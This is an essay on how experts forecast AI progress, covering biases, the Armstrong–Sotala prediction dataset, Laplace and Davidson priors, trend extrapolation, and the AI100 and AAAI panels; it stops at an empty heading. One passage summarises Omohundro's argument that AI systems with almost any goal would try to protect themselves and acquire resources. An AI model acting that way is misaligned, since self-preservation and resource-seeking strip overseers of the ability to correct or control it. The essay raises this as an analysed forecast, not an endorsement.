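Forecasters can be overconfident when they grade their own predictions. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published a book with many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split these into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge as many as they could, in random order. Of the 531 judgements, 42% were "true" or "weakly true", 46% were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were unclear. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned found 102 of 108 predictions correct in one case and 127 of 147 in another. Armstrong and colleagues consider 42% impressive for such specific claims. They conclude that Kurzweil's method of extending trends in computing deserves more attention than his personal judgement, because someone who grades their own predictions so generously will not learn much from the results.

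Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen. If researchers ask one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and another whether it costs more or less than $30,000, the groups' own estimates can differ by as much as $35,000, half the gap between the anchors. People who see the high figure think of Mercedes, while those who see the low one think of Volkswagen. The outdated starting value in LEAP's question on work hours may have had a similar effect. But a starting value also gives people real information, so they should take some account of it. LEAP would have had to show another group a different figure to measure how much the starting value distorted the forecasts.

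People who judge by availability treat an event as likely if examples of it come to mind easily. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus described a recurring pattern in AI of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulties and disappointment. Availability plausibly explains the grand claims, because researchers who have just seen a program work can vividly picture the next success but not difficulties that nobody has met yet.

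Groups that meet in person face pressure to agree. Kahneman and Klein note that doubts and objections gradually disappear as an organisation commits to a plan. A joint report can hide disagreement completely. The split among the OECD's numeracy experts was visible only because each expert gave separate ratings. If they had written one paragraph together, they would have had to compromise or let the more insistent side win, and readers would not have known which had happened.

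Klein's remedy is the "premortem". Members imagine that their plan has failed disastrously and take two minutes to write down why. Each then reads out reasons, beginning with the leader. A forecasting panel could do the same with its forecast. But imagining many ways for things to happen can lead experts to assign probabilities that are too high. When Tetlock had experts break the future of Canada into detailed scenarios, their probabilities added up to 1.58 on average instead of 1. The foxes' added up to 2.09, and correcting the totals afterwards left them no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

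The "Maes–Garreau law", the standard example of wishful thinking in AI forecasting, is wrong. It claims that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala checked 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, and only 12 fell within five years of the expected date of death. If the law held, older people would also predict shorter waits, but in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* the correlation between age and predicted waiting time was −0.017, practically zero. Wishful thinking may still affect AI forecasts in other ways.

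### The 95 predictions and the spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular suspicion that forecasters always predict AI is about 20 years away. Such a date makes a forecaster's work seem important, and the forecaster will probably have retired before anyone can check the prediction.

Two researchers at MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong converted each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the author gave a range. This required some guesswork. AI Impacts points out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be converted to dates 50 years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

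The paper then compared 62 predictions by "experts" with 33 by "non-experts". Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 (39%) of the non-expert predictions. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from those already proved wrong, and that there seemed to be no such thing as an expert on AI timelines. The 2014 paper repeated the claim and added that the two groups' dates were almost equally spread out.

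In 2016, AI Impacts reported that the comparison rested on a misread spreadsheet. The published data recorded how each person had arrived at their prediction, but not whether the person was an expert. "Expert authority" was one of eight possible entries for the method, along with others such as "causal model" and "outside view". Exactly 62 predictions had that label, and the other 33 did not. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the spreadsheet had been misread in this way.

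The "non-experts" therefore included AI researchers who had given an argument for their date, and the "experts" included a journalist. Five people, including Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both groups. The paper had actually found that predictions based on authority look much like those based on something else. AI Impacts considered the grouping too haphazard to be very informative.

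AI Impacts found that predictions differed depending on what the predictors worked on. The dates below come from its *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, and the percentages come from a new analysis by Armstrong, which also covers earlier predictions.

| Group | Median date (predictions since 2000) | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
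| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The groups are tiny, with only 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, six futurists and six others since 2000. The differences between their predicted dates also don't show which group is more accurate. AGI researchers may know something the others don't, or optimists may be more likely to go into AGI research.

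So the claim that experts do no better than laypeople has lost its support, though nobody has established the opposite. The finding that forecasters disagree widely doesn't depend on the faulty column. The predicted dates up to 2100 had a standard deviation of 26 years. By the equation for averages given earlier, the average squared error of a set of forecasts is at least their variance. Whenever human-level AI arrives, the square root of these forecasts' average squared error will therefore be at least 26 years. People made the predictions over a span of 60 years, which explains some of the spread, but predictions made at about the same time also differed by decades.

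The tendency to say "about 20 years" also holds in a weaker form. All the groups except "others" favoured dates 10 to 25 years away, as far as such sparse data can show. AI Impacts removed duplicates and other doubtful entries, and found that among the remaining 65, the wait until the predicted date was distributed similarly for predictions made before and after 2000. The exception was six unusually optimistic predictions from before 1980. Later predictions can resemble past failures without being wrong, since a correct prediction of "in 20 years" looks the same as a wrong one. The median date in the collection was 2030, so about half the predicted dates are still to come.

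The collection also probably leans towards early dates because it consists of public statements. AI Impacts compared it with seven surveys of similar people. About half the surveys gave dates up to 23 years later, and the rest gave roughly the same dates. The groups were so small that the comparison shows little more than the direction of the bias.

### Dartmouth and other famous predictions

Averages over a collection like this don't show how good experts end up making bad forecasts, so Armstrong and colleagues examined five famous cases in detail. Besides Kurzweil's book, they included a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle about whether computers understand language, and a paper by Steve Omohundro arguing that AI systems with almost any goal would try to protect themselves and gain resources. They judged Omohundro's paper strong as a warning of what could happen but weaker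 as a prediction. The other two cases, the Dartmouth proposal and Dreyfus's critique, are useful to compare because the insiders who wrote the proposal were wrong, while Dreyfus, an outsider, was largely right.

McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues asked for support for a summer project at Dartmouth College in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955). They wanted ten people to spend two months finding out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. They thought "a significant advance" was possible on at least one of these if a carefully selected group worked on it together for a summer.

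Few people could have been better qualified. Claude Shannon had developed the mathematical theory of information, and Nathaniel Rochester had helped design IBM's main scientific computer. Marvin Minsky had built a machine that learned using simulated nerve cells, and John McCarthy worked on the mathematics of thought. Armstrong and colleagues find the proposal careful and well organised, and think it would have seemed the most reliable forecast available at the time. But they call it very wrong, because every task proved much harder than it suggested. That is slightly harsh, since "a significant advance" on one problem is a modest and vague promise. Still, the group clearly misjudged the scale of the work, as machines that converse fluently on almost any subject took more than 60 years.

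Kahneman and Klein's conditions help explain the mistake. The four had years of quick feedback on what computers could do, but only with problems they could describe exactly. Computers already did calculations that only very capable people could manage, so it was natural to assume that everyday language, which every child learns, would be easier. The four had no experience that could have corrected that assumption.

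They also misjudged the obstacles, which insiders ought to be better at judging. They conceded in their proposal that computers might be too slow and have too little memory, yet wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but people's inability to write programs that made full use of it. Rochester's IBM 701 had about nine kilobytes of memory. Much of the recent progress has come from using far more computing power and data.

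Dreyfus had no particular expertise in computing, and he made himself unpopular with AI researchers by comparing their work to alchemy. Yet he correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade, and saw that ambiguity and context would make language difficult for machines. He then went too far, suggesting that digital computers might be near their limit. When Armstrong presented the paper online, a reader objected that Dreyfus was included only because he had turned out to be partly right. The criticism is fair, because most outsiders who contradict a field are wrong, and five famous cases can't show how often insiders are wrong. In 1965 there was little reason to trust a philosopher over the people building the machines. Armstrong and colleagues think the researchers should at least have started watching for the cycle of success and disappointment that Dreyfus described, which they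 could have done without accepting anything he said about the mind.

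## How a panel turns the history of AI into an estimate of trends

Dreyfus and the researchers he criticised had watched the same ten years of AI but drew opposite conclusions about what would come next. Events alone don't determine a forecast, so a panel that opens its report with a history of AI has to decide when the history starts, where to divide it into periods, what to measure, which past cases to compare AI with, and how to continue the trend. Its members may make these choices without noticing, since each one looks like part of telling the story.

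### When the history starts

Most histories of AI begin with the Dartmouth workshop in 1956. A panel could instead start in 2012, when a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin and researchers began turning to the methods behind today's systems. A simple formula for estimating the chance of an event that has never happened shows how much the starting date can matter.

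The formula comes from Laplace's rule of succession, named after the mathematician who used it to ask how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow. Suppose every year of research has the same chance of producing AGI, and at the outset any value of that chance from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. After n years without success, the chance that next year fails too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance of m more failures in a row is a product of m such fractions, in which almost everything cancels:

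(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

The chance of success within the next m years is whatever remains, which is m/(n + m + 1).

Counting from 1956 to 2026 gives 70 years without AGI, so the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. Counting from 2012 gives 14 years and a chance of 10/25, or 40%. Only the starting date differs between the two calculations, so they illustrate how sensitive the rule is to that date, and neither is a forecast. The rule would be a poor forecasting tool anyway, because it gives the first year of research a 50% chance of success and the first ten years 91%. Counting in months instead of years would raise the 91% to 99%.

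Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, developed the idea into something more usable. The model keeps the assumption that each period of research is a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors* explains, but the user also chooses how likely the first trial was to succeed. If that chance is 1/N and the other settings stay as Laplace had them, the formula becomes

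m/(N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson's central choice was 300, so someone in 1956 would have given the first year of research a 1 in 300 chance of producing AGI. With that value, the chance of AGI in the ten years from 2026 is 2.6% counting from 1956 and 3.1% counting from 2012. The starting date now hardly matters, because someone who never expected quick success learns little from 14 years of failure and not much more from 70. With N at 100, the two answers are 5.6% and 8.1%. Most of the disagreement now comes from the choice of N rather than the starting date.

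Davidson also considered the objection that people have been trying to automate their work since society began. If the count starts in 5000 BC and every year has equal weight, the central estimate for AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to about 0.2%. But technology advanced far less in a Bronze Age year than in a recent one. When Davidson weighted the years by technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 counted as only 139 modern years, and the estimate rose to 3.1%.

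### Where one period ends and the next begins

Histories of AI usually describe booms alternating with "AI winters", when research slowed and interest faded. Sarma and colleagues think another winter is possible and list potential causes, including a technical plateau, tighter credit, a public backlash and regulation. A panel that sees the present as the latest boom will naturally look for signs of these.

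A panel that treats deep learning as the start of a new period may decide that the earlier slumps are no guide to the future. The scale of spending gives that decision some support. In the 1980s, companies and governments invested in expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. The most ambitious project of that time, a knowledge base called Cyc, received roughly $500 million over a decade. By 2025, the largest technology companies were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. This compares one project with an entire industry, but the gap would still be huge in a fairer comparison. Spending on this scale might make a slump less likely, or only more painful.

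Whether a panel treats the last few years as one period or several can matter just as much. The research organisation METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete on its own half the time, based on how long the tasks take people. From 2019 to 2025 that length doubled about every seven months, and it may have grown faster towards the end. METR put it at nearly five hours for a leading model in December 2025. Three more doublings would bring it to about 40 hours, a full working week. That would happen in September 2027 if each doubling took seven months, or in December 2026 if the doubling time had fallen to four.

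Forecasters had to make this choice with only about a year of faster progress to go on. Todd (2026), a member of LEAP's panel, recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or slow to the older rate. Todd often forecast something halfway between the two, but AI stayed on the faster trend. The compromise was reasonable given so little data, and a longer history would not have helped much, because the question was whether the older trend still applied.

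### What to measure, and on what scale

Two panels can agree on the dates and still describe the same years differently, because a panel that relied on test scores would see a sudden leap where one that relied on economic statistics would see little change. According to Todd, AI's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. But AI assisted with only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and Todd found no large effects on employment or economic output by autumn 2026.

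Test scores are popular partly because they are easy to collect. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* argues that the easier a task is to test, the less it resembles professional work, which depends on context and much that nobody has written down. Developers may also train their systems for the particular tests that people watch. Scores can therefore rise faster than usefulness. When a history uses milestones such as chess and image recognition instead, the gaps between them depend on which ones the historian includes. Avin adds that people have usually been wrong about which tasks would be hard for machines, so a milestone that seemed close to human intelligence beforehand may turn out to be a small step.

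In Davidson's model, the forecast depends on the unit used to measure AI's history. The central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% using calendar years, 8% using years of work by AI researchers, and 15% using computing power. The number of researchers and the amount of computing power were both growing quickly, so the 16 years to 2036 would contain a large share of all the effort ever made. A panel that thinks AI advances mainly through more computing power should expect AGI sooner than one that thinks it mainly takes time.

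Once the panel has a measure, it has to choose a scale. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 5% to 15% in a year. A forecaster could extend the trend in a straight line by adding ten percentage points every year. Another option is to use the odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one. The odds rose from 5/95 to 15/85, a factor of about 3.35, so the forecaster would multiply them by that factor every year and convert the result back to a percentage.

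| | Straight line | Constant growth in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Last year | 5% | 5% |
| This year | 15% | 15% |
| In one year | 25% | 37% |
| In two years | 35% | 66% |
| In three years | 45% | 87% |

Both forecasters have continued the trend, but after three years their forecasts are 42 points apart. The odds method suits a test score better because its growth is slow near zero, fast in the middle and slow near 100%, which it never exceeds. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the best scores rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024. A straight line through those two points would have passed 100% by 2026.

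Todd names this as one of two main reasons people underestimate the speed of progress. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, but someone who sees only a two-point gain can easily expect 10% to be followed by 12%. This is why early results on a hard new test look unimpressive even when the trend is steep.

But the odds method is more sensitive to small errors. If the test had 100 questions and the first model had answered seven correctly instead of five, the forecasts would be 29%, 49% and 69%. Those two lucky guesses would lower the three-year forecast by 18 points, compared with six points for the straight-line forecast. The questions that models still miss at high scores may be the hardest ones, or some may have faulty answer keys. Scores would then level off sooner than the formula implies.

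### Continuing a trend

Trend extrapolation has the advantages that anyone can check the data and that similar methods worked fairly well for computer chips. Sarma and colleagues also point out that independent trends can support or contradict each other. If computing power, test scores and the length of tasks all point the same way, a panel can be more confident than if it had only one trend.

When a trend is exponential, a small disagreement about its past growth rate leads to a large disagreement about its future. The computing power that developers use to train leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Both rates fit that history, but over five years, fourfold annual growth multiplies computing power by about 1,000 and sixfold growth by nearly 8,000.

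A trend also depends on resources that may run out. Computing power keeps growing only while someone pays for the chips and electricity, and one estimate is that developers will use up the stock of good public text written by people sometime between 2026 and 2032. A panel can't determine by extrapolation whether synthetic data will replace that text. The experts' knowledge of the field should help most with questions like this, but a panel doesn't use that knowledge if it only extends the trend.

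### Which past cases to compare AI with

Forecasters can look at what happened in similar cases instead of extending AI's own trend. These cases form the reference class, and the frequency of an outcome among them gives a starting estimate that the forecaster then adjusts. This is difficult because AI belongs to many classes at once. Davidson used four to estimate how likely the first year of research was to produce AGI. The last column below gives the resulting chance of AGI by 2036 for each class, counting from 1956.

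| Reference class | Chance in the first year | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | 1 in 300 (cautious) to 1 in 50 (optimistic) | 4% to 12% |
| Major technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | below 1 in 100 | below 9% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1 in 130 | below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1 in 170 | about 6% |

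Davidson considered the first class the most relevant. Its data covered 11 successful projects, which took a median of 75 years to complete. Because the data left out failures, they made success look more common than it is. The conjectures had the best data but were the least relevant. This trade-off is common because events that closely resemble AGI are rare, so there is little data on them.

A reference class can also go out of date. The rate for conjectures came from a time when only people worked on them, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

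After combining different units, starting dates and a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, Davidson arrived at an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. Davidson chose many of the weights by intuition and expected other people to get different results. Davidson also deliberately left out how close current systems are to AGI. In 2021, Davidson thought this omission made the near-term estimates too high, but it may well make them too low now that the systems of 2026 are far more capable.

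### The case for slow change

The most common historical comparison for AI is electricity. Electric light bulbs were available by 1879 and London and New York had generating stations by 1881, yet an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*. In steam-powered factories, one engine drove a whole production line, and many owners at first just replaced it with a large electric motor. The bigger gains came when they gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factory around the work.

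David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe a "productivity pause" of about three decades in the United States, followed by a surge in the 1920s. Anyone extending the trend from the end of the pause would have missed the surge. In an earlier version of the paper, David and Wright also compared American and British factories. They found some features of electrification in both countries and others only in the United States, so the delay wasn't a fixed property of the technology. Steam was also slow to produce gains. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, cited by the IMF (2025), found that they came only after 1830, partly because steam-powered industries were at first too small a share of the economy to matter.

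A panel can use the analogy to estimate the length of the delay, but not when it starts. If the delay is two to four decades and begins in 2012, large productivity gains from AI should arrive between 2032 and 2052. If it begins with ChatGPT's release in late 2022, they should arrive between 2042 and 2062. The economist Paul Krugman thinks electrification is a good comparison but wants to give other episodes equal weight. The boom after the Second World War raised productivity without radical new technology, and the one driven by information technology in the 1990s ended disappointingly early.

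The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the fullest argument for slow change. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they reason that AI brings benefits and harms when people use it, and that four things must happen first: researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, users learn to work with them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and many of these limits lie outside the technology, so AI could not remove them by improving its own design. American air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. In slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects transformative effects "over decades".

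They also dispute the evidence for fast adoption. In their view, ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users in two months mostly reflects curious people trying a free app. A year later, it had apparently reached only 200 million. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

That last example also supports the other side. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the product began choosing the reasoning model automatically, and use of that model rose dramatically. One product change overcame a delay that had seemed to come from people learning slowly.

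The best objection goes further, and is that sufficiently capable AI might adapt itself to an organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that delay its own use. Electric motors could not redesign a factory, so people had to work out how to use them. If AI can do this work itself, the technologies in the reference class lack the feature that matters. The blogger oliviahelens makes the related point in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a lack of intelligence isn't what delays the modernisation of air traffic control. Their answer is strong for regulated or physical work but weaker for work that a company can reorganise without anyone's permission, such as AI research.

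### The case for accelerating research

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which the decisive change happens inside one fictional AI company. By mid-2027, AI agents become good enough to do most of the company's research, and progress becomes ten times as fast as it would be with human researchers alone. The faster research produces better agents, which speed up research again. The scenario draws on trend extrapolation, war games and expert feedback, according to Manuel's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the companion piece on the last stage, assumes that AI matches the company's best engineer at every coding task in March 2027. Its median estimate of the time from there to superintelligence is about one year, with wide margins of error.

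Narayanan and Kapoor expect a past pattern to repeat, while *AI 2027* takes trends from the recent past and adds a feedback loop that has never operated at full strength. Its forecast date for superintelligence then depends largely on how strong the loop is. Suppose superintelligence would take ten more years of research at today's speed. If every two years' worth of progress doubles the speed of research, the ten years of research take less than four (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛). If the same amount of progress raises the speed by only 20%, they take about seven.

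The strongest reason for doubt is that there is little historical evidence about this number. Algorithmic progress may bring diminishing returns, and a company with ten times as many researchers but the same computing power can't run ten times as many experiments. Sarma and colleagues note that automating more of the research doesn't guarantee faster progress, because the extra effort may only maintain the current pace as the problems get harder.

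AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group expected AI to speed up research less before that point. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then gave median dates about a year and a half earlier for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Changing a forecast in response to evidence is sensible, but shifts of this size within a year mean that nobody should plan around a single date. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events have moved about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

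The detail of the story shouldn't count as extra evidence. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving one plot element perhaps a 10% or 20% chance, and said that any specific claim about an AI's exact goal is unlikely to be right. Technical trends also seem easier to extrapolate than social ones. Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the world of 2026 "eerily accurate". They say its predictions about social effects mostly got the direction wrong, which Kokotajlo conceded.

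*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor 2025) records a joint statement by the two groups that AI mostly behaves like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, if it does. They expected AI to reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028 and still fail at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. They disagree mainly about whether automated research would then break the pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. They also warn that mixing the two views can produce an inconsistent one. A panel that chooses a midpoint between them may end up with a forecast that neither argument supports.

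### Ranking AI against past technologies

LEAP's members twice rated AI's impact on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 marks an epoch, like the rise of humans. Panelists gave a probability for each level that AI might reach by 2040, which let them divide their forecasts among several reference classes.

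In spring 2026, the experts on average gave a 35% probability to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, leaving about 30% for the lower levels. The superforecasters' figures for the top three levels were almost the same. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the summer 2025 and spring 2026 answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common first choice moved from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". The public's average hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

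About three-quarters of the experts and superforecasters stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. The rise in the averages does not show these shifts in both directions. The averages also treat every step as equal, although the step from electricity to agriculture may be much larger than the one from credit cards to electricity.

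The scale's main weakness is that its rankings rely on hindsight. Electricity is at level 8 because of what it did over a century. Someone ranking it in 1900, some 20 years after the first generating stations, might have put it well below that. Similarly, 2040 will be only 18 years after ChatGPT's release. A panelist who expects AI to matter as much as electricity eventually could therefore still give it a low level for 2040, while another might answer level 8 because AI seems to be heading there, and the averages don't show which way panelists read the question.

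### Why the past looks predictable

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in experiments published in 1975. Participants read about an obscure nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which could have ended in four ways. Fischhoff told some of them nothing about the result and told each of the other groups that a different outcome had occurred. People who were told an outcome generally thought it had been more likely all along, and they found the facts that pointed to it more relevant. The effect remained when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know the ending.

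It is easy to make the same mistake with the history of AI. Once we know that the expert systems of the 1980s disappointed their investors, their limitations look obvious and the slump looks inevitable. Historians also tend to call a period of rapid growth a boom if a slump followed it, and the start of a revolution if the growth continued. The claim that "every AI boom has ended in a winter" is therefore partly true by definition, and is weaker evidence about the present than it seems.

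Success looks inevitable in retrospect too. A panel writing in 2030 could easily describe AI's breakthroughs in mathematics as the natural result of rising test scores. But Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem. The scores were available to everyone at the time of the survey, but there were also reasons to think that solving problems with known answers was different from having new ideas. A tidy history would probably leave out those reasons.

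Panels can partly guard against this by testing their method on the past. They could set aside everything after 2020, use the same kind of starting date, measure and scale, and compare the resulting forecast with what happened. Members would still know which measures turned out to matter, so the test would make their method look more accurate than it is. Forecasts that people wrote at the time don't have that problem, and they also record outcomes that seemed likely but never happened.

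## Why a historical overview gives a small group authority, and when it should

Few readers will test a panel's method on old data. They open the report, find a knowledgeable account of the last 70 years, and give more weight to what the same people write about the next ten. This is often reasonable, but the reasoning has more steps than readers tend to notice:

1. The panel's account of what happened in AI is accurate.
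2. The panel knows why it happened.
3. The same causes will keep operating, or the panel can tell which of them will change.
4. Therefore the panel can judge where AI is heading.

A good historical overview is evidence for the first premise. It may also support the second, if the panel argues for its explanations instead of only stating them. The third premise is about the future, so a panel could be wrong about it even if every date in its history is correct.

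### Describing, explaining and predicting

People can be good at explaining events but bad at predicting them, or the reverse. Geologists can explain an earthquake in detail soon after it happens, but they can't predict the date of the next one. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from repeating cycles in their records without a physical theory of how the Sun and Moon move.

In AI, several explanations fit the same history but lead to different forecasts. When neural networks began winning image-recognition contests in 2012, researchers had recently gained large collections of labelled pictures, fast graphics chips and better training methods. Someone who thinks data mattered most should expect trouble when developers run out of good text. Someone who credits computing power should expect progress to last as long as investors keep paying for chips, and someone who credits new ideas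 has little reason to name any date.

The AI100 panel of 2021 knew the relevant history. Its report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), identifies transformers, the design behind today's language models, as the standard approach to processing language, which in hindsight was probably the most important thing to notice. Yet insiders still underestimated how far scaling up that design would go, as Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) notes.

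A rough calculation illustrates how little an accurate history proves about forecasting. Suppose 30% of the groups that might write such a report are good forecasters. Facts about AI's past are easy to find, so 95% of the good forecasters and 80% of the others write an accurate history. A reader who finds the history accurate should then raise the probability that the group forecasts well from 30% to

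0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 34%

A history full of mistakes should lower the probability that a panel forecasts well from 30% to about 10%, so readers learn more from a bad history than from a good one. A good record on earlier forecasts would be stronger evidence than either. If 70% of good forecasters and 20% of the others had such a record, finding one would raise the probability to 60%. These numbers are invented, but an accurate history is weak evidence whenever poor forecasters can write one too. Tetlock's political experts knew a great deal but barely beat chance, which suggests that they can.

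### Why confidence and detail persuade people

*Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) tested the "confidence heuristic", the habit of taking confidence as a sign of knowledge. Participants compared two imaginary financial advisers who had estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. The advisers' estimates fell on the correct side of 50% equally often, but one adviser gave moderate, well-calibrated probabilities and the other gave more extreme ones. Participants tended to prefer the more extreme adviser and to think that adviser knew more.

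The preference can lead people to choose the less accurate adviser. Suppose both advisers favour the correct outcome for 75 of 100 stocks. One always gives the favoured outcome a 75% chance and gets an average Brier score of about 0.19. The other always gives it 95% and gets 0.23, which is hardly better than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time.

The heuristic isn't foolish in daily life, where people who know more often are more confident and lose face when they're wrong. It works badly on a panel whose forecasts have no dates, because nobody can ever catch the members out. A joint report may also seem more confident than any of its members, since it leaves out their individual doubts. (That is an inference from the experiment. Price and Stone studied advisers' probabilities, not historical overviews.)

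Detail has a similar effect. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman reported an experiment with 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul in 1982. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The second scenario can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the suspension and adds an invasion. But the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

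Each forecaster saw only one version, so this result avoids a common objection to experiments of this kind, that people who see both options may read the shorter one as "a suspension without an invasion". It is less clear which group made the mistake. The invasion gave people a reason for the break in relations that they might not have thought of, so perhaps the estimate of 0.14% was too low. A detailed scenario can therefore help forecasters find neglected possibilities, as long as they remember that it is only one of them.

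A forecast that describes a chain of events becomes less likely with each uncertain step. If it has six steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole forecast has a 26% chance of coming true. A history is also a chain of causes and effects, but all its steps happened. After following dozens of those steps to the present, readers of a panel report easily forget that the next ones might not happen, because the report describes both in the same style.

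### The AI100 and AAAI panels

Two recent projects show how small expert groups combine history with an outlook. Stanford's AI100 has published three reports, in 2016, 2021 and November 2026. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) describes the first, which examined how AI was starting to affect eight areas of city life. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published its presidential panel's *Future of AI Research* in March 2025. According to AIhub's *AAAI presidential panel* (2026), Francesca Rossi, then the society's outgoing president, led the work, which covered 17 topics and aimed to identify the trajectory of AI research.

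| | AI100, 2021 | AI100, 2026 | AAAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 17 | 12 | 25 |
| Fields | Computer science, engineering, law, political science, policy, sociology, economics | Researchers who build AI or study its effects on society | Almost entirely AI research, across many specialisms |
| Use of history | Reviews progress since 2016 and annotates the earlier report | Answers the 2021 questions again and revisits that panel's predictions | Sketches the history of each topic before its trends and open problems |
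| Dated forecasts with probabilities | None in the section summaries | None among the 12 takeaways | Mostly lists research challenges instead |
| Main conclusion on trends | Fully general AI is still far off | Scaling is running into limits on data and computing power | Most researchers surveyed doubt that scaling alone will lead to AGI |

AI100's standing questions are its best feature. The committee that oversees the study wanted each panel to answer the same 12 questions because it takes two points to define a line, a principle it credits to the founder, Eric Horvitz. The questions date from the second report, so AI100 has only just got a second set of answers. Two sets also can't show whether change is speeding up or slowing down, which was the hardest thing to judge about AI between 2021 and 2026.

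Constantin reports that the 2026 panel expects the next phase of AI to rely on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. This forecast is hard to prove wrong, because a model that reasons for longer uses more computing power for each answer, and readers could disagree about whether that is the end of scaling or another form of it. The panel also warned, to its credit, that its report would be out of date by the time people read it. That warning applies more to the description of current systems than to the claim about limits, which is supposed to hold for some years.

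The AAAI panel also surveyed 475 people, and 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is useful evidence of what researchers believed in 2025 and how widely they agreed. As a forecast, it has the same weakness as the AI100 claim, because the question had no deadline and developers keep changing their approach. If AGI arrives, people could argue over whether the "current" approach produced it.

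### What a history does for the reader

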